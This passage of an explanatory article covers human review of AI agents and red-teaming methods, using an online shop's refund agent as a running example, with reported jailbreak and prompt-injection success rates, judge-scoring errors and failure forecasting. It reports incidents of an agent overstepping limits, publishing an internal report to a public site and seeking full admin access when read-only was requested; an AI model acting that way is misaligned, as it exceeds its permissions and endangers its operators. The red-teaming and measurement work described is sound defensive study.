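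Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

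Programming skill helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether people resolve more silent defects after a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the overall rate was about the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%), so any effect may be brief or may not exist.

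Factual errors are also easy to miss. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, with 12 people in each, on how people check the work of a web-browsing agent. One task in the first study was to find out how much a family of four would save on four aquarium visits by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a person could correct the agent. In a shopping task, one participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, although the cart in the browser showed only two.

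The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the final study, participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy in judging the answers barely changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (0.85). Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but the results are worrying because a shop that measured only speed and staff confidence would conclude that the display worked. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found this more of a problem with displays that emphasised the overall process. A reviewer could similarly approve a draft reply that promises 60 days for returns if it described a sensible search of the shop's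 policy pages.

### Why reviewers miss bad actions

When bad actions are rare, careless approval looks like good judgement. Suppose one in 1,000 of the refunds that reach the shop's supervisor is seriously wrong. If she gets 40 prompts a day, she will see a bad refund about every 25 working days, so on most days she could approve everything unread and do no harm. If a careful check takes 30 seconds, she will spend more than eight hours checking for each bad refund she sees, and she may still not recognise it. She can't judge from her daily experience whether the effort is worthwhile.

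Approval fatigue adds to this. Its effect is hard to separate from that of rarity in Anthropic's data, because a tester who had answered 50 prompts was tired of them and had also just seen 50 harmless ones. The two problems need different remedies, since a break might relieve fatigue but would not make bad refunds any less rare.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe two biases that affect even a rested reviewer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Every approval prompt encourages both, because it opens with the agent's conclusion. The supervisor reads "refund $340, broken coffee machine" before she sees the customer's photograph, so she looks for a broken coffee machine in it.

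Some prompts don't give reviewers enough information to catch a bad action, however carefully they read. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, a routine command in Python projects. The command runs whatever code the file contains, but the prompt doesn't show that code. More care would help only if the reviewer opened the file.

Loss of skill, the subject of Bainbridge's irony of automation, happens more slowly. Wu and colleagues add, drawing on Bainbridge, that when a system fails less often, people get less practice at catching the failures that remain. Improving the agent can therefore make its supervisor worse. None of the experiments above followed reviewers over months, so they do not show such a decline. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' results does suggest how much a loss of skill could matter.

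Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make the problem worse. Developers may treat user approval as a sign of success and use it to train or evaluate the next version of an agent. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour such summaries, and later reviewers will have even less reason to look closely. They present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed it.

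### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, some for agent developers and others for the organisations that use agents. Theirs is a position paper with no new experiments, though it builds on research into automation and interface design. Other studies have partly tested some of the ideas.

Several of the proposals deliberately slow the reviewer down. The supervisor could read the customer's ticket and record her own decision before she sees the agent's, which would prevent anchoring. Or the screen could prompt her to state the assumption her approval rests on. Both take time, so they suit a few large refunds better than many small ones. Users may also resist them. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems that reduce their overreliance on AI.

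Other proposals would involve people less often, either for decisions that need human judgement or to review a batch of related changes at once. The 39% rejection rate for plans hints that people engage more with larger units of work. In Yan's experiment, however, the standing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% and let more overreach through, so fewer prompts will not always help. A reduction is more likely to work if a firm "allow" or "never" settles the easy cases and the remaining prompts are worth reading. In its announcement, Anthropic similarly recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, despite the 13.6% result.

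Zhong and colleagues built and tested a form of batch review for file changes. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also lists what each command changed, which addresses the problem of the uninformative prompt by showing the user effects instead of commands. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents themselves noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes waited for the user to accept or reject them, but the results do not show how often a person would reject them. The method is also difficult to apply to refunds, which are hard to undo.

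Mitchell and colleagues also want organisations to measure their reviewers' performance, for example by planting known errors, which they call canaries, and counting how many the reviewer catches. In effect, Anthropic's experiment gave each tester one canary. The shop could add one false refund request a day to the supervisor's queue, with the wrong account number in it, and have the software block the payment whatever she decided. If she caught 10 of the first 40, her miss rate on that kind of error would be 75%, with an uncertainty range of about 59% to 87%. The shop could then use its own figure instead of one taken from coders or simulated travellers. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, since obvious fakes would make her miss rate look too low. Planting errors would also make bad requests more common, which might itself keep her more alert.

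Review times can be an easier way to detect inattention. If the supervisor spends less and less time on each request while her approval rate stays the same, her attention may be slipping. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data for performance reviews. It also gives reviewers a reason to game the measure, for example by leaving a request open for a minute without reading it.

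Telling reviewers what they missed may also help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% (10 of 36) to 51% (18 of 35). The study had no comparison group without feedback, so the improvement could equally have come from practice with the interface or from suspicion about what the study was testing.

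The remaining proposals are to give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks, have them regularly work without AI help to maintain their skills, and ensure that they gain nothing from approving an action. None of the experiments described here tested these proposals. The one about incentives needs little proof, however, because if the shop rewards its supervisor for the number of tickets she closes, stopping to question a refund slows her down and reduces her reward.

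## How a red-team exercise is run

A red team provokes bad actions in advance, when no customer's money is at stake, whereas reviewers at a checkpoint have to catch them as they arrive. The organisation first decides which system and version to test, who might cause harm, and what counts as harm. It then chooses testers, who try to make the system cause that harm. Somebody scores and ranks the results, the system's owner fixes what it can, and the testers try again.

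### What to test

The online shop could test the model alone by sending it prompts, or test the support agent with its instructions, order records and refund tool. It could also test the whole process, including the supervisor who approves refunds above $200. Majumdar and colleagues recommend testing both the model and the system around it, because findings from each test help testers plan the other. For example, if the model readily believes anyone who claims to work for the shop, the system testers know to try that claim on the refund tool.

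Testing a system that acts also takes different methods from testing one that writes. An agent can answer politely while doing harm through a tool, for example by apologising for a broken coffee machine while refunding the wrong person. Anthropic describes three internal incidents, all stopped by its classifier, in which Claude went wrong during ordinary work. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, somebody asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to obtain a role with full administrative control. A tester who read only the agent's messages might have thought it was being helpful.

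Testers of an agent have to inspect its tool calls and whatever those calls changed. They also need a mock environment, where a refund appears to go through but no money moves. Scale AI, which sells red teaming, says in a podcast for business customers that building these environments was the hardest part of its earliest work testing agents.

A red-team result also depends on the exact version tested. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, against coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the approval classifier on, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. The test used the versions available on 17 July 2026. OpenAI had updated its automatic reviewer by the time Anthropic published the result three weeks later, and Anthropic acknowledged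 that the update could change the figures. Trajectory Labs also connected both products to a browser through its own software, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions.

The organization should record the model version, instructions, tools and settings, since a change to any of them can make a result out of date. Scale AI warns that model upgrades often improve performance while loosening safety limits.

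### Possible attackers and a list of harms

Scale AI simulates three kinds of user: an ordinary user who means no harm but may get a harmful answer anyway, a low-skilled troublemaker who wants to embarrass the company, and a skilled attacker with time and resources. For the shop, these might be a customer with a confusing request, a prankster who wants a funny screenshot, and a refund thief. Scale AI guesses that less than 10% of users are malicious. Simulating only the skilled attacker would be a mistake because, according to research that Majumdar and colleagues cite, real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers.

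The company then draws up a grid with classes of attack on one side and types of harm on the other. Some attacks are technical, such as planted code, and others rely on conversation, such as wrapping a request in fiction. Scale AI separates content harm, such as misinformation or hate speech, from enablement harm, where the output helps someone do damage in the real world. An empty square marks a combination that nobody has tried.

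IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* describes how Scale AI writes the list of harms itself. Each project starts with a document of about 15 categories. Some are general, such as violence and deepfakes, and others are specific to the client, such as discussing a competitor or giving bad legal advice. For every category the team writes examples of safe, borderline and bad output. Part of the shop's list might look like this:

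| Harm | Safe | Borderline | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirected refund | Refunds the card that paid | Refunds a new card because the customer says the old one expired | Refunds a stranger's account |
| Disclosure of personal data | Gives a verified customer her own address | Confirms a street name that the customer guessed | Reveals another customer's address |
| False promise | States the 30-day return period | Suggests that the shop might make an exception | Promises 60 days |

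The borderline column makes the shop decide in advance whether a new card is acceptable. If the shop leaves the question open, two people will score the same refund differently.

The test prompts also have to match the list. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a published comparison of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. One merely asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The original study had reported a success rate above 80% in that category against two OpenAI models, but many of the answers it counted as successful jailbreaks may have been acceptable.

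### What people and automated attackers contribute

Specialists recognise harm that others would miss. A payments investigator knows what refund fraud looks like, and a consumer lawyer can tell when a reply commits the shop to something. Skilled red teamers also adapt as they learn how the system responds, which Scale AI's *Test and Evaluation Vision* treats as a requirement of expert testing.

Ordinary users make requests that a specialist would not think of, and they show whether the system causes harm when nobody is attacking it. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, describes a team with backgrounds in fields such as renewable energy, music education and photography. Such variety helps because, according to findings cited by Majumdar and colleagues, most employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of languages, culture, history, law or ethics, and most tests are only in English.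 Majumdar and colleagues also warn that the work can harm testers psychologically, since they spend all day reading and imagining unpleasant things.

Automated attackers let red teams run more tests than they could by hand. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that fully manual testing became impractical at Microsoft as the number of products grew, so the company built a tool called PyRIT to supplement human judgement. In a typical automated attack, an attacker model writes an attempt, the target replies, and a judge model scores the reply. The attacker uses the reply and the score to write a better attempt, and repeats the process until it succeeds or reaches a set limit.

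Scale AI tests with automated prompts first, then with human testers. In one project for a professional services firm, the human testers got the agents to break their rules 68% of the time during a task that took several exchanges. Scale AI reported this figure itself without giving the number of attempts, and the testers were deliberately trying to cause failures.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), by Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, describes a tool that automates red teaming. All three work for Dreadnode, which built the tool. An operator types a goal in plain language, and an agent chooses the attacks, runs them, scores the replies and writes up the findings. In May 2026 they reported a test on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, in which the tool pursued 68 goals through 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 individual trials, in about three hours without the operator writing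 any code.

Its coverage was narrower than those totals suggest. The trial used three of the tool's more than 45 attack methods and four of its more than 450 ways of transforming a request. The goals covered only harmful content and bias, and the target was a model that produced text and had no tools to misuse. Dheekonda and colleagues say that a full assessment takes days, compared with weeks of manual work, but they did not time a manual team on the same job or compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

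Their headline success rate of 85% should be read with similar caution. It is the 573 findings divided by the 674 attacks, but the judge classed only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones. The other 253 were refusals, so at least 152 of the 573 findings must be refusals. Without them, the success rate is about 62%. Another reason for caution is that the same model was both attacker and judge.

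Dheekonda and colleagues cite an earlier study, also with Dreadnode authors, of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. If participants chose their own methods, part of the gap may exist because stronger participants preferred automation. The shop can't tell from either result whether an automated attacker would notice that a polite, correctly formatted refund had gone to the wrong person.

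### Scoring by people and by models

The usual summary of an exercise is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure the testers were looking for. A person or a program has to decide which attempts succeeded. A human scorer compares each response with the harm list, which works only as far as the scorer can check the response's claims. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as Attack Success?* that a programmer can tell whether code would work but may accept an invented fact about an unfamiliar country. The shop would want someone from its payments team to score refunds and someone who knows the returns policy to score promises.

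People are too slow to read thousands of responses, so most exercises use software to score them. Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of scorer affects the measured success rate. They ran an automated attack with 520 harmful requests against each of two older Llama models, and one researcher labelled all 1,040 responses. By her labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on one model and 5.0% on the other. Eight automatic scorers judged the same responses and gave success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%.

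Some of the disagreement came from different definitions of harm. A scorer that searches for refusal phrases counts any response without one as a successful attack, even an obviously silly fake news story. Other disagreements came from errors, such as when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When a model judge rated responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did.

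These differences can change which product looks safer. One classifier rated the older Llama model as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI's tool rated it as less vulnerable (3.5% against 7.7%), though only the second gap remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A model judge with criteria for harm in its instructions came closest to the human labels. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that those labels came from one person and can also be wrong.

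Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of scoring error. Let s be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate will on average be

r = h × s + f × (1 − s)

In the paper's example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The reported success rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different mistakes on each system. These rates result if it labels 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed attacks as successes on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

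As with a guardrail, a judge's false alarms matter most when real cases are rare. Suppose the shop's red team makes 1,000 attempts and 10 succeed. A judge that flags nine of those ten but also flags 5% of the failures will report about 59 successes, nearly six times the real number. If the shop has measured h, the share of real successes the judge flags, and f, the share of failures it flags, on a sample that people labelled, it can estimate the true success rate as s = (r − f) / (h − f), where r is the reported rate. It should measure h and f separately for each system and class of attack. With only 59 flagged attempts, it could also have a person read them all, plus a sample of the rest to look for misses.

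Judges can do much worse than this on difficult material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses from attacks on four open models, then had four judge models score a selection balanced between harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample included only responses that another judge had already flagged, so it left out the easy refusals that make up most of an ordinary test. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

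The same study shows how a weak judge can inflate an attack's success rate. One method generates many responses and keeps the one that a judge rates as most harmful, which gives the judge many chances to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one. In one comparison, this method had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for these false alarms.

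The number of tries per goal affects the measured success rate, even with a good judge. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts mentioned earlier to an older Llama model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and at a high temperature. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The original study had reported 31% with a single try, though it used a different judge.

Actions can be easier to score than text. After each attempt, a program can check the test ledger for refunds to accounts that did not pay for the order, which requires no judgement about tone or intent. It is harder to decide whether the user authorised an action.

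### Ranking and repairing what the testers find

Dreadnode's tool ranks a finding by its category of harm and by how fully the target complied. This is quick, but full compliance with a trivial request does little damage. When Anthropic graded real coding sessions, it scored the harm from 0 to 10. An overwritten scratch file scored 0, rows deleted from a production database 7, and a leak of the company's entire source code 10. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. For attacks, the shop should also consider how easily someone could repeat them. A trick that yields one $15 refund does little harm, but it becomes serious if a thief can automate it.

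Not every finding needs a repair. Scale AI advises clients to decide which failures they can tolerate, perhaps with a warning to users, and Majumdar and colleagues agree that an organisation can accept some risks as long as it knows about them. For the rest, they recommend tracking each finding, repairing the worst first and checking that the repair causes no new problem. The safe and borderline examples in the harm list are useful again for that check. For example, if the shop stopped all refunds to new cards, it would block every attack of that kind but also refuse refunds to honest customers whose cards had expired.

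### Apollo Research's test of the Claude Code classifier

A test of Claude Code's approval classifier shows the full cycle of finding flaws, fixing them and verifying the fixes. Anthropic brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, for a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the classifier would block them. The attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Apollo also used existing benchmarks and a more dynamic form of testing, according to its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026).

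Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. For the retest, Apollo used a held-out set of attacks that it had kept from Anthropic throughout. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

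The two changes are roughly consistent with the totals. Out of 1,000 attacks with a 12% miss rate, the old classifier misses 120. If the new one catches half of those but misses 2% of the 880 that the old one caught, it misses about 78 in total.

The held-out set matters because a developer who has seen an attack can block it without fixing the underlying weakness. Suppose the shop's red team gets a refund by posing as a manager called Dave. The shop could block every message that mentions Dave and pass a retest with the same messages, but an attacker using another name could still get a refund. This kind of fix would not have helped Anthropic against attacks it had never seen. A held-out set works only once, though, because a developer who studies the results can start tuning against it. Apollo also supplied both sets, so the hidden attacks may have resembled the shared ones more than another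 attacker's would.

The fall from 12% to 7% is weaker evidence than the held-out result because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. Anthropic does not give the number of attacks or the miss rate on the held-out set alone, so outsiders cannot calculate the uncertainty. Apollo's account confirms the method and that Anthropic carried out Apollo's recommendations, but it contains no miss rates, so Anthropic is the only source for the percentages. The published results also give no false-alarm rate for the retest, so the classifier may have missed fewer attacks simply because it had become stricter about everything.

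Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. Apollo designed its attacks to find where the classifier fails, and Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Bad actions in ordinary use are mostly mistakes and overreach, and the classifier could miss a larger or smaller share of them.

Apollo also had questions that affect the scoring, about what a user has to say to authorise an action and whether a classifier should block a risky change when the agent writes it or only when the agent runs or publishes it. A tester who expects a block when the agent writes the change will record a miss, even if the developer thinks the classifier should block it only when the agent runs or publishes it.

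### The criticism that red teaming is too technical

Majumdar and colleagues object to the habit of testing models without the systems around them. They also regard red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking, which should involve lawyers, policy staff, ethicists and experts in the field where the system will work. They think it should cover the system's whole life, from the first proposal to retirement. At the shop, such a team would examine things that an attack success rate doesn't measure. It would ask whether refunds need an AI agent at all, whether staff ignore alerts because so many are false, and what happens to stored conversations when the shop replaces the agent. It would also look for slower effects, such as customers learning which complaints get them money.

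Narrow technical tests can prove that a failure is possible, while lawyers and managers in a broad discussion might only suspect it. Chouldechova and colleagues, who are strict about comparing success rates, accept that much red teaming serves as an "existence proof" and needs no measurement. One recorded case of the agent refunding a stranger is enough to justify a repair.

Some practice is also broader than the criticism implies. Scale AI, a vendor describing its own service, says that its harm lists include legal and commercial risks and that many of its testers have no technical background. Majumdar and colleagues concede that their programme would be hard to coordinate and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to systems whose behaviour is probabilistic and depends on their social setting. They do not compare broad and narrow exercises, so it is unclear how many additional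 serious failures the broad kind would find.

The criticism is most convincing as an argument for testing the whole system. It is less clear that every question about a project belongs in a red-team exercise. Whether to use an agent for refunds is a decision for management, and a shop that counted that discussion as red teaming might launch the agent before anyone had tried to attack it. A modest first step would be to include the refund tool and the supervisor's queue in the test, and to ask a customer-service worker and a consumer lawyer to help write the harm list.

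## What a red-team result says about failures in use

Suppose testers get the support agent to refund a stranger in 40 of 1,000 attempts. This proves that the failure is possible, but it does not show that 4% of refunds will go to strangers, because the testers wrote their messages to cause that failure and ordinary customers do not. If none of the 1,000 attempts works, the shop learns only that those attempts failed, and a routine ticket that nobody thought to try may still go wrong every week.

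How often a failure happens in use depends on what people send as well as on how the agent responds:

failure rate = Σ w(x) × p(x)

Here x is a possible input, w(x) is its share of the traffic, p(x) is the chance that the agent fails on it, and the sum runs over all inputs. A red team looks for inputs with a high p(x) and learns nothing about w(x). A trick message that works half the time but makes up one ticket in 100,000 causes one failure per 200,000 tickets. A routine kind of ticket that the agent gets wrong once in 1,000 times but that makes up a tenth of the traffic causes 20 failures per 200,000 tickets. Jones, Tong and colleagues warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can also miss failures by looking in the wrong place.

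Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared two ways for OpenAI to predict how a new model will behave after release. One uses difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The other simulates ordinary use by taking a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the simulated replies and, after release, in real ones.

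When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. This comparison covers at most 27 cases (nine kinds of forbidden content in three releases), and OpenAI was testing its own method on its own models.

The simulation also estimates how often a failure will occur, usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating, which it estimated at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools whose results depend on outside data. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the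 same as the previous model's, partly because many rates barely changed. The shop could copy the method by replaying last month's tickets through a new version of its agent, but it would need a mock refund tool that behaves like the real one.

### Different prompts and repeated samples

An agent can respond differently to the same message, so a tester who sends each message only once may miss a failure. A message that works one time in 20 will look safe in 95% of such tests.

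Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured what single attempts miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they took one reply at temperature 0 and 10,000 at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply in one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
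|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts in the last column if even one of its 10,000 replies is harmful, so the column does not show that Llama-3.1-8B usually complies. This also makes the column very sensitive to mistakes by the model that judged the replies. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies would mark about 63% of the requests even if every reply were safe. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made fewer mistakes than that, at least on that model's replies. Some of the increase may also come from the higher temperature.

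Different wording can change the risk even more. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. The chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most dangerous of the 25 versions.

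Failures cluster on particular inputs in harmless tasks too. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers. One problem asks how many blue golf balls a juggler has, and about 82% of one model's errors on it came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A tester could repeat the problem with any other fraction thousands of times and learn almost nothing about how often the model fails. (Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over several runs before they counted an error. This filters out random slips, so it makes the clustering look stronger.)

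These results suggest how a team should spend a limited number of attempts. If it draws m messages at random from the traffic and sends each one k times, the variance of its estimated failure rate is

B/m + W/(m × k)

where B measures how much p(x) differs between messages and W is the average random variation in the outcome for one message. For a fixed total of m × k attempts, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as m grows. So 1,000 messages sent once each give a better estimate of the overall rate than 100 messages sent ten times. Repeats are useful for another purpose, which is to find out how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

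### Success after many attempts

An honest customer usually sends a ticket once, but a thief using a script can send the same one until it works. If a message has success probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The team has to calculate this for each message before averaging.

Suppose two sets of 100 attack messages each have an average success rate of 2% per attempt. Every message in set A works 2% of the time, while in set B two messages always work and the other 98 never do. If an attacker tries each message 50 times, about 64 messages in set A can be expected to work at least once, compared with only two in set B. A report that gives only the 2% average therefore doesn't show how many messages would work if an attacker kept trying.

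Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts increases. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes simple changes to the text of a request did worse than another attack, ADV-LLM, on a single attempt, but was doing better by 15 attempts.

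Feng and colleagues also predict the result of many attempts from a smaller number. They assume that success probabilities across harmful requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and they fit its two parameters to the number of successes per request. One parameter, α, determines how quickly more attempts wear down the requests that have not yet succeeded:

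S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

S(n) is the share of requests that succeed at least once in the n attempts the team has made, and N is the larger number of attempts it wants a forecast for. If 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is about 70%. In the researchers' own tests, forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 missed by less than two percentage points on average (the paper gives both 1.25 and 1.66), compared with about 12 for a simple baseline. A fitted α applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so the shop would have to refit it after changing any of them.

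### When every test passes

A team that sees no failures can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. The chance of a clean result in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, as for repeated use, and the upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that would make this chance only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

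p ≈ 3/n

If a red-team test makes n independent attempts and none causes a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the failure rate were higher than that, more than 95% of such tests would have found at least one failure. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero.

After 300 tests without a serious error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. If a shop's support agent made a serious error in one action in 1,000, it would still pass 300 tests in a row about 74% of the time. Ruling out that error rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 clean tests, and ruling out one error in a million would take about three million. These figures assume that the tests are independent and drawn from the population of cases the shop wants to know about.

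### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attempts (72 scenarios, ten runs each) succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The main difficulty in interpreting this result is independence. Anthropic gives no upper bound, so the bounds here are simple arithmetic from its counts.

If the 720 attempts against a model were independent, the bound would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. If the ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent results, and the bound would be 3/72, or about 4%. The right figure is probably between the two. A standard correction for grouped tests divides the total by 1 + (r − 1) × ρ, where r is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 720 attempts count as about 131 independent ones,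 and the bound is 2.3%. The correlation cannot be estimated from these results because every outcome was the same.

The same problem affects the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its 5.83% rate represents 42 successes in 720 attempts. Those successes could have come from 42 scenarios that each worked once, or from five that worked eight or nine times each. In the second case, a different selection of 72 scenarios could easily have produced a much higher or lower rate.

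Both bounds apply only to the kinds of attack that the 72 scenarios represent. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, which makes the test more credible, but it had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that is not in the results. The test therefore measured how well those attacks transfer to newer models, and an attacker who worked directly on Opus 5 might do better. In August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode, and Willison (2026) reports his claim that it works 80% of the time. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* lists three successes in five runs for the main version, and three in five and four in five for two forms of a variant. Rehberger cautions that these samples are small, and three out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. His attack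 does not contradict the zero in 720, because that result concerns other attacks.

The zero also gives little information about how much the classifier helped. With permission checks turned off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, there were two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a fall from two to zero could easily be chance. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. This is much clearer evidence that a review step can stop attacks, though the reviewer was OpenAI's.

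### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Few teams can run three million tests, so researchers have looked for ways to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, start with a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that this particular query produces the failure (the p(x) of the formula above). A query that fails once in 1,000 replies is far more dangerous than one that fails once in a billion, though a single reply to each would almost always look safe. The method has four steps:

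1. Draw a sample of queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the score that, say, only one query in 90,000 would reach, and convert it back to a probability.

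The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. Under that assumption, the logarithm of the worst query's probability of failure shrinks in size by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If, for example, the worst query in 100 had a failure probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 had one of 10^−4, the exponent would have shrunk by a third. It would then shrink to about −2.7 for 10,000 queries and −1.8 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 queries would fail about one time in 60.

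The researchers tested the method on two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, using model-written queries meant to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, the predicted probability for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse forecasts.

Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by over three orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction.

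Most of these tests also used a stand-in for harm, the chance that the model would write one exact sentence, such as a one-line recipe for chlorine gas. They used this measure because software can calculate it from the token probabilities without generating thousands of replies. In a smaller test with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were right about when the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

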